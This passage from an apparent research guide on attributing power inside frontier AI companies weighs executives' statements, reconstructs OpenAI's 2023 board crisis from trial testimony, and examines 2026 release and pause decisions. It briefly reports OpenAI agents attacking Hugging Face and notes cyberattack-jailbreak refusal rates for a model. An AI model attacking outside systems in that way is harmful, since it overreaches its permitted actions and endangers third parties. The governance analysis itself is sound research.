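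This ranks statements by how much the speaker risks in making them, but even a risky statement can leave out what matters. In the perjury case *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the lawyer should have noticed that the answer didn't fit the question. Anyone reading an AI executive's testimony should check whether each answer addresses the question asked.

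Each statement in a securities filing needs to be weighed separately. The Straits Times quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company's governance could lead to decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". This warning protects Anthropic, because investors who received it have a weaker case if they sue, so it is weaker evidence than a true admission against the company's interest. Anthropic also claims to have a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment", which a court could not easily find false. Its description of who elects the directors is much better evidence, because an error there would be easy to prove.

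Internal messages can be better evidence than testimony of who decided something, even though they carry less legal risk for the people who write them. People write them to colleagues who know the facts, often before anyone expects a dispute. Private notes also have the advantage of being written early. According to Mint's *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'*, notes Dario Amodei took while working at OpenAI featured prominently in a New Yorker article about whether colleagues could trust Sam Altman. However, Amodei chose what to write down, and he now runs a competitor to OpenAI.

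Talks to staff are somewhere in between. In a Bloomberg film from June 2026, transcribed by Cockatoo, Amodei describes speaking to the whole company for an hour every two weeks, "totally uncensored", with about 3,000 people listening. He would find it harder to misdescribe a project that hundreds of them had worked on than a meeting of five people.

### A coding sheet for statements

The researcher copies the exact words, from a recording if there is one, and then fills in six fields.

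- **The decision meant.** This should be one of the five frontier AI decisions, or a note that the statement concerns something else. In the interview transcript *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Bloomberg's Emily Chang mentions Anthropic's backers, including Amazon and Google, and asks who is "really calling the shots". Amodei answers that he has kept criticising chip sales to China even after signing more partnerships. His answer is about his freedom to speak. It doesn't tell us who decides on a training run or a compute contract.
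- **The step claimed.** "I suggested it", "I signed it off" and "I ran it" are claims about initiation, ratification and implementation. "We decided" could mean any of them, so the entry should be "unclear".
- **The date.** This means the date of the decision and the date of the statement. Interviews may also have a recording date. Bloomberg published Amodei's on 17 June 2026, but he qualifies one answer with "at least at the time of taping". Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, so it matters whether he spoke before or after his lawyers had reason to worry about what he told investors.
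- **The audience.** This means the people the speaker was addressing, such as investors, recruits, a regulator or a court.
- **The speaker's interest.** The researcher should note what the speaker gains if people believe the statement. A statement that hurts the speaker deserves more weight, provided the harm is real.
- **What would show the claim false.** This could be a document, a witness or an event. If the researcher can't think of one, the statement is an opinion and shouldn't count as evidence of control.

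### Why people claim too much

Some people exaggerate deliberately, but honest people also overstate their part in shared work because they remember their own contributions best. Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, asked married couples how much of the responsibility each partner had for 20 household activities. For 16 of them, the partners' estimates of their own shares added up to significantly more than 100%. The list included unflattering items such as causing arguments, so vanity can't explain all of the excess. Three executives who each claim half the credit for a release may therefore all be sincere.

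Managers may also overrate what their supervision achieves. In *Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement Bias*, Jeffrey Pfeffer and colleagues (1998) asked people to supervise someone preparing a watch advertisement. Some saw only the final version. Others commented on a draft but learned that their comments would not reach the person doing the work. A third group believed that theirs did. The final advertisement was always the same, yet people rated it more highly when they thought they had helped supervise it. The experiment measured opinions of the product rather than claims about who made it. Still, an executive who sincerely believes that her review improved a model could be making the same mistake.

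Hindsight can also distort executives' accounts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Likewise, an executive who remembers always expecting a model to succeed may have had serious doubts at the time.

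Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past—Or Is It?*, asked hospital chief executives to describe the strategy their organisation had followed two years earlier, and compared their answers with what they had reported at the time. In 58% of cases the two didn't match. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) replied that researchers needn't give up on such accounts, because an unreliable questionnaire can produce disagreement even when memories are sound. Both sides' work supports asking executives about specific events, such as who attended a meeting, rather than what the company was trying to do.

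An executive's estimates can also vary from one account to the next. Amodei said in February 2026 that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). In the interview published in June, he said "probably half". Anthropic was hiring fast, so both figures could be right, but they sound more like impressions than diary records.

### What managers can report reliably

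Finkelstein (1992), in *Power in Top Management Teams*, measured executives' power with 13 indicators that an outsider can count, covering formal position (such as titles and pay), ownership, expertise, and prestige (such as seats on other boards and an elite education). Managers' own perceptions of power broadly supported these indicators, so their impressions of who is powerful aren't arbitrary. But some of the indicators will be little use inside an AI company. Anthropic's seven founders own almost the same number of shares, so ownership can't show which of them has the most power. Prestige partly measures how well known someone is outside the company.

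In *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms*, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015) surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs about who makes which decisions. Chief executives were least likely to share or delegate decisions about mergers and acquisitions. They delegated more on investment, debt, payments to shareholders and dividing capital within the company. They also delegated more in large or complex firms, and less when they knew a project well or had been in the job long.

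The survey is also self-reported, but its respondents were answering academics' questions about particular decisions and had no reason to impress investors. It offers two starting guesses about AI companies. A chief executive may decide on a ten-year compute contract herself, as other chief executives do with acquisitions, and let someone else divide the chips each quarter. A chief executive who used to train models may also delegate less of that work than one who didn't. Nobody has tested either guess on frontier developers.

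### Why people claim too little

Underclaiming is harder to notice because it sounds modest. Saying "the team decided" is safer for an executive than saying "I approved it", which makes her an obvious person to sue or call as a witness if the model causes harm. If she admits to having a veto, she may also have to explain why she didn't use it.

A company's position on regulation can affect how its executives describe their influence. A company that wants to avoid new rules has reason to emphasise its internal checks, while one that wants rules for everybody may emphasise how little it can do alone. Courtesy can also distort these accounts, since a chief executive may give her staff more credit than they deserve.

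### Three claims on the sheet

The table applies the sheet to three claims about power at frontier AI companies.

| | Altman, 2023 | Amodei, June 2026 | Laboratory leaders, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The board can fire me | The trust can bring about my removal | No company can slow down alone |
| Decision meant | Who is chief executive | Who is chief executive | Unclear: training, release or both |
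| Step claimed | Monitoring, by the board | Monitoring, by directors the trust elects | None, because they are denying that they have the power |
| Audience | A technology conference | Bloomberg's viewers | The public, governments and competitors |
| Speaker's interest | To appear accountable | To appear accountable and avoid a government takeover | To win support for common rules and share the blame |
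| What would show it false | The board tries to dismiss him and he stays | The trust's directors try to dismiss him and he stays | One company slows down and others follow |

### Altman on his own board

In June 2023, Chang asked Altman at a Bloomberg conference why people should trust him. He replied that they shouldn't trust any one person, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Five months later the board fired him, and Time reports that he was chief executive again after five days.

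His claim about the board's formal authority was correct. But he was answering a question about trust, so the audience could reasonably conclude that the board was an effective check on him, which was much more doubtful. In March 2024, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure.

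Altman's later comment is better evidence than his earlier one because he was describing something that had happened and conceding that his earlier reassurance had been too strong. He risked little by saying it, though, because he had his job back by then. He also told Fridman that he had accepted the dismissal at first and fought it later, which a researcher can check because it is a claim about events.

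### Amodei on the trust

The reports of Amodei's interview differ on whether the trust can dismiss him directly or only through the board. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, he said that the trust can appoint and remove a majority of the board and, through that authority, can remove him. Sina's *AI巨头CEO自曝：公司治理机构可随时解雇我* (2026), a Chinese account, lists dismissing the chief executive among the trust's own powers and quotes him as saying that the trustees could do it at any time if they wished.

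TweakTown's version agrees with the prospectus, but Sina's doesn't. NDTV Profit points out that the prospectus gives the trust power over directors but no direct power to dismiss Amodei. A researcher who relied on Sina's version might blame Amodei for a translation error, so checking the recording is important.

Anthropic described the same trust very differently in 2023. Two weeks after Altman's dismissal, a spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", and still couldn't terminate employees once it had appointed most of the board. Time reports that investors and clients were asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether what happened at OpenAI could happen there, and that he told all of them it couldn't. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had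 talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening.

The two descriptions are compatible, because the trust's power over Amodei is indirect. In 2023, Anthropic was speaking to people who feared instability, and it emphasised the limits of the trust's power. Amodei emphasised the power itself in 2026, when he was explaining why the government shouldn't take over Anthropic. The trust had also become stronger by then, since in 2023 it elected only one of five directors.

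Amodei's claim leaves out the kill switch that Jesse Fried and his co-author described a month earlier in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). Whether "at any time" holds also depends on who is on the board, and in early October one of the trust's seats was empty.

Nobody has tried to remove Amodei, so we can't tell whether the process would work. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from OpenAI's example that real power in an AI company may not match the documents. Amodei could make a more informative statement by promising not to rally employees or investors against a decision to remove him, since thousands of people would know if he broke that promise.

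It also isn't clear how much his removal would change, because his sister Daniela would still be in charge of daily operations. In the Bloomberg film, Chang says to the Amodeis that the whole leadership team reports to Daniela and nobody reports to Dario. Daniela confirms this, and Dario calls the arrangement "incredibly freeing".

### "None of us can slow down alone"

The third claim is partly a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, and the individual statements they report are less uniform. Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work. It would be a mistake to code these as four separate claims of powerlessness, because people can agree with an essay without endorsing every sentence in it.

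The claim can also mean at least three things. Taken literally, it means that a company can't slow its own work, which is false, because companies paused work on their own in 2026.

An executive's claim to have little influence can also mean that one company's slowdown wouldn't slow the others. This is a claim about Dahl's M. If a competitor has a 30% chance of delaying its next model whether or not Anthropic pauses, Anthropic's power over that delay is zero. Amodei's account suggests that it may sometimes be higher. In June he told Chang that if most of the industry does the right thing, the rest can do little but come along. In September, Altman matched Amodei's commitment to give outside evaluators permanent access. But a company gives up much less by matching that commitment than by matching a pause, so this is weak evidence that competitors would slow down too.

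Finally, leaders who say they can't slow down alone may mean that they won't, because it would cost their companies too much. On this reading, the cost depends on the company's competitive position. Amodei withheld Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. An Anthropic executive says in the Bloomberg film that this decision hurt the company "enormously" in commercial terms, and that it is very hard to do something like that without being the leading company.

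Mythos isn't evidence that Anthropic slowed its research, however. The same film includes the statement that the model had greatly accelerated work inside the company, including on the next models. Anthropic held back a public release while internal deployment continued. Anyone who cites Mythos as proof that a company can slow down alone should say whether they mean delaying a release or slowing research.

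When the leaders say that they can't act alone, they spread the responsibility and support rules that would also bind their competitors. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf* reports that Amodei told CBS in an interview that companies should work together on safety standards, perhaps including the speed of releases, but that government had to be involved. But telling the public that your own industry is moving too fast is awkward shortly before selling shares, so the admission about speed deserves more weight than the claim that nobody can do anything about it alone.

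### What colleagues and former staff add

Colleagues can check an executive's account because they saw some of the same events and have different interests. A researcher can ask each colleague separately who could have delayed a particular model, and then ask for an occasion when one of those people did. The second question helps distinguish colleagues who have seen someone use influence from those who infer it from a job title.

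Colleagues and executives sometimes appear to disagree when they are answering different questions. In November 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that nobody who had carefully read his work could conclude that he believed this, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). Axios's unnamed sources were describing a common view among staff and Amodei was describing his own, so both accounts can be accurate. Axios also cited an old slide presenting the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A researcher would need to know who wrote the slide and for whom before treating it as company policy.

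Former directors and staff can speak more freely, but they have interests too. Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman, told the Wall Street Journal that the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). She also said an OpenAI lawyer had told her she would breach her duties if she didn't resign immediately. She had reason to defend her vote, but her conversation with the lawyer is a specific event that another person could confirm or deny.

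Toner later said that the board learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. Her statement is good evidence that the board didn't ratify the release, but weaker evidence that Altman or anyone else deliberately hid an important decision from it. OpenAI staff had treated the launch as a low-key research preview, and many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice it either.

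Departing employees may also be about to join a competitor. Jan Leike announced his move to Anthropic in the same month that he criticised OpenAI's attention to safety. His complaint is still credible, partly because Altman accepted it and said "we have a lot more to do". Amodei is also a former OpenAI employee, so his comments about Altman need the same caution, as do Altman's comments about Anthropic. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reports Altman's worry that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, and reads it as a veiled reference to Amodei, although it could describe OpenAI just as well.

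Many former employees say nothing in public, but their silence shouldn't be taken as agreement with executives' accounts. Kelsey Piper reported for Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and had threatened the vested equity of those who refused. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from those terms, but until then even mild criticism could have cost them a lot of money.

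Nominations also favour visible people. In *The Romance of Leadership*, Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich (1985) gave participants short descriptions of companies' results and asked what had caused them. Participants gave leaders more of the credit or blame when the results were extreme. Frontier AI companies have had extreme results, and their chief executives are often in the press, so even well-informed colleagues may overestimate how much those executives personally decided.

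Public resignations create a similar problem. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads a safety team, said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both know a great deal about the technical work, but these statements are about risk and don't identify who approves a training run. The attention they received doesn't show that either of them had much influence over training runs.

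Nominations are most useful when they name someone the press usually overlooks. The Information ran the headline "Anthropic's CFO Wields Power Behind the Scenes". That gives a researcher a reason to ask former staff whether the CFO controls the size of compute contracts, the division of chips between teams, or only the budget, though a headline can't establish the extent of that control.

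## Reconstructing the removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

Complaints from former directors and staff are easier to weigh against a dated record of what the people involved did. Such a record exists for the removal and return of Sam Altman. OpenAI's board dismissed him as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to rehire him the following Tuesday. The people involved openly wanted different things, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later produced sworn testimony and private messages from several of them. A jury rejected the suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict doesn't settle who held power in 2023, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but researchers can still use the evidence.

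### Six steps

Reconstructing a decision means applying Dahl's decisional method to a single case. The work has six steps.

1. **Fix the outcome.** This case has three: the dismissal, the rehiring and the choice of new directors. The same person can win one and lose another.
2. **Build a dated timeline**, starting with records from the time and labelling later recollections as such.
3. **List who could propose, approve or block** at each point, on paper and in practice.
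4. **Record what each person wanted beforehand.** Otherwise, someone who joined the winning side late will look powerful.
5. **See whose preference prevailed**, and who changed sides on the way.
6. **Test rival explanations** by looking for evidence that one of them predicts and the other doesn't.

### What the documents predicted on 16 November

The board of OpenAI's non-profit had six members. Two of them, Altman and company president Greg Brockman, were executives the board was supposed to supervise. Brockman also chaired the board. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the non-profit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

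Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat, and neither investors nor staff could vote on who ran the company. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026) reports that Microsoft had a contractual right to take part in "major decisions" affecting its commercial use of OpenAI's technology. It isn't clear whether choosing a chief executive counted as one.

Positional analysis therefore predicted that, if a dismissal needed four of the six votes and both executives opposed it, the other four directors would all have to agree to remove Altman. Any one of them could block his dismissal, but if all four wanted him out, he would go, and nobody outside the board could bring him back. The prediction was right about his removal but wrong about his return.

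### How the dismissal began

Sutskever gave sworn evidence in October 2025. According to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial copy posted on the forum LessWrong, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He didn't call this planning because removal hadn't seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. A researcher who looked only at the board of November 2023 would miss how much those departures mattered.

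Sutskever discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and one or all of them (he thought most likely D'Angelo) asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

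He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". This secrecy made the dismissal possible, but it also prevented the directors from sounding out the staff or Microsoft first.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reports that Altman testified they would say only that he hadn't been consistently candid. He warned them that announcing his removal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop. The board gave the public the same reason, adding that his lack of candour had hindered its ability to do its job. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair.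 It expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he quit that day. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), The Information reported that three more people left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Over the weekend, Altman talked to directors about coming back. Sutskever testified that the board also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. In a public statement quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied that she arranged the call and that the others favoured a merger. Sutskever and Toner agree that the call took place, so the board at least heard about an alternative to Altman. In Sutskever's account, Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

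On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati had championed Altman's return while running the company, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Shear soon threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman by Sunday evening, and that it also offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees.

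On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and restored Altman. The final number of signatures is uncertain. Press reports at the time mostly gave more than 700, from about 770 employees, while *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, an unsigned web summary, gives over 750. On either figure, at least nine in ten employees signed, including Sutskever. He testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026), and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary".

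**On Tuesday 21 November,** the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board.

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo gave way while they still had all their formal power. After Sutskever changed sides, they could have outvoted him three to one, and nobody had the right to overrule them.

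### Who wanted what

| Person or group | Before the dismissal | By 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Altman's removal | Altman's return, to save the company |
| Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo | Altman's removal, by their votes | Accepted his return, without a board seat for him |
| Murati | Had discussed his removal and supplied screenshots | His return |
| Microsoft | No known wish for a change | Altman at OpenAI, or else at Microsoft |
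| Staff | Not known | His return, by their letter |
| Altman | To stay as chief executive and director | To return, even without a seat |

The four directors removed Altman on Friday. By Tuesday, Altman, the staff and Microsoft had secured his return as chief executive. But he did not regain his board seat, which indicates that the outgoing directors still had bargaining power. They could delay their resignations, and no new board could take office quickly without their votes.

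### Why the threat to leave worked

OpenAI's employees had no vote, but much of the company's value depended on their knowledge. Fama and Jensen's account of complex organisations explains why a board would leave decisions to people with such knowledge, and suggests why it would struggle to replace them all at once.

Employees who threaten to leave also need somewhere to go. Microsoft could supply chips and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, but it would still have lacked the people who built that technology if the staff had not joined. The staff would have had to find money and compute elsewhere if Microsoft had not backed them. Pressure from the staff and pressure from Microsoft strengthened each other, so it would be a mistake to credit the outcome to only one of them.

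Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he made the offer to reassure customers and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News.

The number of signatures doesn't show how many people would have left, or why they signed. According to a report reposted by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to stop the company falling apart. That reason supports Altman only indirectly. Money may also have mattered. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* notes that the dismissal coincided with a tender offer, in which employees could sell their shares for cash. Others may have signed because everyone around them had.

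Influence within the staff was probably uneven too. More than 700 people signed, so removing one ordinary signature would have changed almost nothing, and that person's M is close to zero. Losing the director of research on the first night may have mattered a great deal. A researcher should ask former directors which departures worried them most.

The staff's threat worked without their having to carry it out. But they couldn't reinstate Altman themselves. The directors still had to vote, so the record of formal authority is useful even though the people who held it lost.

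### Who chose the new directors

The best evidence is a text thread from 21 November between Altman and Microsoft's Nadella, Kevin Scott (chief technology officer) and Brad Smith (president). Lawyers introduced it during Nadella's testimony in May 2026, with the board candidates' names visible for the first time. Scott's verdict on Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, was "strong, strong no", which GeekWire used as the title of its article. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors, and neither joined the board.

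This looks like a veto, but nobody has shown that either would have joined if Microsoft had said nothing. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann in the thread, and she became a director in March 2024, nearly four months later. But the new board might have chosen her anyway, since she had run the Gates Foundation.

Summers is a better test because he got a board seat despite Microsoft's doubts. By the evening, Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial" and the choice was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept it to save the company, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

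Microsoft's objection therefore didn't decide the matter, though Altman seems to have believed that a firm refusal would be a problem. He also disliked parts of the deal, so someone on the other side must have had enough influence to make him accept them. The thread doesn't show who first proposed Summers or who insisted on keeping D'Angelo, so those questions are best put to the outgoing directors.

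Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, GeekWire reports. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters outside court that Nadella had confirmed he was the one to "personally vet and approve" the new directors, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. The messages support the claim that he vetted them, but don't show that anyone needed Microsoft's approval. Nadella is right that the board had the formal authority to ignore his suggestions, but his answer doesn't address whether it could easily have done so while trying to stop its staff from moving to Microsoft.

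### The law firm's review

The special committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 included Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the settlement with Altman. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that OpenAI published only a summary.

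In the summary, published by OpenAI, WilmerHale attributes the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. The firm concluded that concerns about product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances were not the cause. It also found that:

- the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons;
- the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems, and didn't foresee that it would destabilise the company;
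- they acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond;
- they had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him.

The new board read these findings and endorsed the decision to rehire Altman. Altman's supporters can cite the last finding in their favor, and the former directors can cite the first.

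Given later testimony, the firm's distinction between trust and safety seems less clear. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", and one of its examples of alleged lying concerned a safety review. A director who thought Altman had been untruthful about that review could honestly have said that her objection was about trust or that it was about safety.

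### What the earlier board knew about releases

Directors can't monitor a release they haven't heard of. Toner also testified under oath that she learned about ChatGPT from Twitter and "was used to the board not being very informed about things", Lopatto reports. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so her agreement with Toner would be weaker evidence if it were about Altman's character. But it is about whether the board had advance notice, and OpenAI's own records could easily contradict her if her testimony were false.

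Local News Matters (2026) reports that Toner said the same about GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. The other reports of her testimony mention only ChatGPT, so a researcher should check the transcript before counting this as a second release.

The third case is GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. By Toner's account, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without that review after Altman told the directors it didn't need one. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that he was not telling the truth.

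Several witnesses have repeated this story, but they may not be independent. Sutskever included it in his memo, but testified that he had heard it from Murati, had never asked the lawyer concerned, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Until a document or the lawyer confirms the claim about legal clearance, it should count as evidence from one witness. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman has denied that the board fired him for lying and attributes the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

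Some decisions reached the board. Zilis voted on the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested 10 billion dollars, and the directors considered a large energy supply deal with a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. The board ratified at least some of the contracts that paid for compute, but it apparently had no part in launching ChatGPT. A finding that the board controlled OpenAI would be too broad, even for the months before it dismissed Altman.

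The next table sorts the main claims by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Altman consulted Microsoft about new directors | Documented in messages; Nadella confirmed it under oath |
| Nadella objected to two candidates | Documented and sworn |
| The new directors needed Nadella's approval | Disputed; Musk's lawyer implied it, and Nadella testified that the board could ignore him |
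| The board had no notice of ChatGPT's launch | Sworn by Toner and Zilis |
| Altman misreported legal advice on a safety review | Sworn by Murati; others mostly repeat her |
| Most directors favoured a merger with Anthropic | Sworn by Sutskever; Toner disputes it |
| Lack of trust, not safety, caused the dismissal | WilmerHale's conclusion; the full report is unpublished |

### Did the board ever have real authority?

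Altman had told an audience in June that the board could fire him. On one reading, it had that power formally but never had real authority over who ran OpenAI. It could take away his title, but it couldn't make anyone work for his successor. It also relied on him for information, and Piedmont Exedra reports that McCauley testified the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Each interim chief executive either wanted him back or demanded proof against him.

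On the other reading, the board had real authority but wasted it by failing to explain its decision. Altman did lose his job on Friday, and nobody ignored the decision or sued to block it. Nadella testified that the directors should have told him about the incidents behind their decision, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. Shear also asked for evidence. The directors had 52 pages of allegations but gave the public little more than one sentence. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, which suggests that nobody had found out what they thought.

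Dahl's measure helps state the difference between the two readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a badly prepared dismissal had a 10% chance of keeping Altman out for a month. Careful preparation might have raised this to 15% on the first reading and 70% on the second. Only the badly prepared dismissal happened in November 2023, so the events are consistent with both readings.

Murati and Sutskever knew the allegations better than almost anyone, yet both ended up supporting Altman's return, which suggests that a better explanation would not have been enough. Sutskever did so because he believed the company was about to collapse, so he might have held firm if the staff had been calm. Murati's case is stronger evidence, because she was already working for Altman's return before Monday's letter.

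The first reading is also too strong, because a board that never had real authority could not have kept Altman off the new board or kept D'Angelo on it.

The two readings also overlap. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have stopped any discussion he heard about, the directors couldn't prepare properly without losing their chance to remove him, so their poor preparation was partly a result of weak authority. If Sutskever was wrong, they could have taken another month, hired advisers and lined up a successor.

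Some evidence could still separate the readings:

- **Board minutes and legal advice from that week.** These might show why the directors gave so few details. A choice to protect their sources could have gone the other way, while legal advice that left them no option would make better preparation less realistic.
- **Microsoft's internal messages before Sunday evening.** If Nadella was ready to work with another chief executive once he had an explanation, the second reading becomes more likely. By 7.31 that morning, Scott was already telling colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, in an email published by Internal Tech Emails (2026).
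- **Employees' messages from before the letter.** They would show whether people were angry about losing Altman or about not knowing why.
- **Drafts of the settlement.** Terms that Altman first refused and later accepted would show how much bargaining power the directors still had.
- **The directors' own reasons for giving way.** By Sutskever's account, Toner had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. If she believed that, the staff's threat alone doesn't explain why she agreed to the deal.

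Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever why the board had decided to resign and reinstate Altman. The copy of the transcript on LessWrong does not include an answer, so the full transcript is the first document to request.

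## Who decided the releases, pauses and withdrawals of 2026

Musk's lawsuit gave outsiders sworn testimony and private messages about 2023. They have much less evidence about the main decisions of 2026, mostly company announcements and press reports that quote unnamed officials. The same six steps still work, but the researcher has to record three things separately for each decision: who was supposed to decide under the written rules, who the company said had decided, and what anyone outside the company has confirmed.

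### GPT-6 Astra

It is easy to take the arrival of GPT-6 Astra for a single decision, but OpenAI made at least five.

- **6 August.** OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, a day before it announced this. Reuters reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.
- **The training pause.** After its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls.
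- **28 August.** It restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had held back for longer.
- **1 September.** It designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.
- **3 September.** It began the release.

Most of these details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), where the company uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify a person or a committee. Formally, Sam Altman or someone he designated had the authority to decide on the release after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee could have halted it. Stokel-Walker was still describing the rules this way on 19 November. It is unknown whether Altman made the decision himself or what the advisers recommended.

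The restart and the release also involved different models. The larger runs that OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra, so someone who could have blocked the restart might have had no say over the release a week later.

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it applied the Critical label, and it announced in the same post as the label that the safeguards were good enough for release. It may have broken no rule, since it reports that it put new safety and security requirements in place before the restart. But if the duty to halt begins with the label, whoever chose the date of the label also influenced whether that duty ever applied.

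Someone had to judge whether Astra's test results were good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other defences besides refusals, but the results alone could not determine whether the remaining 8.5% was acceptable.

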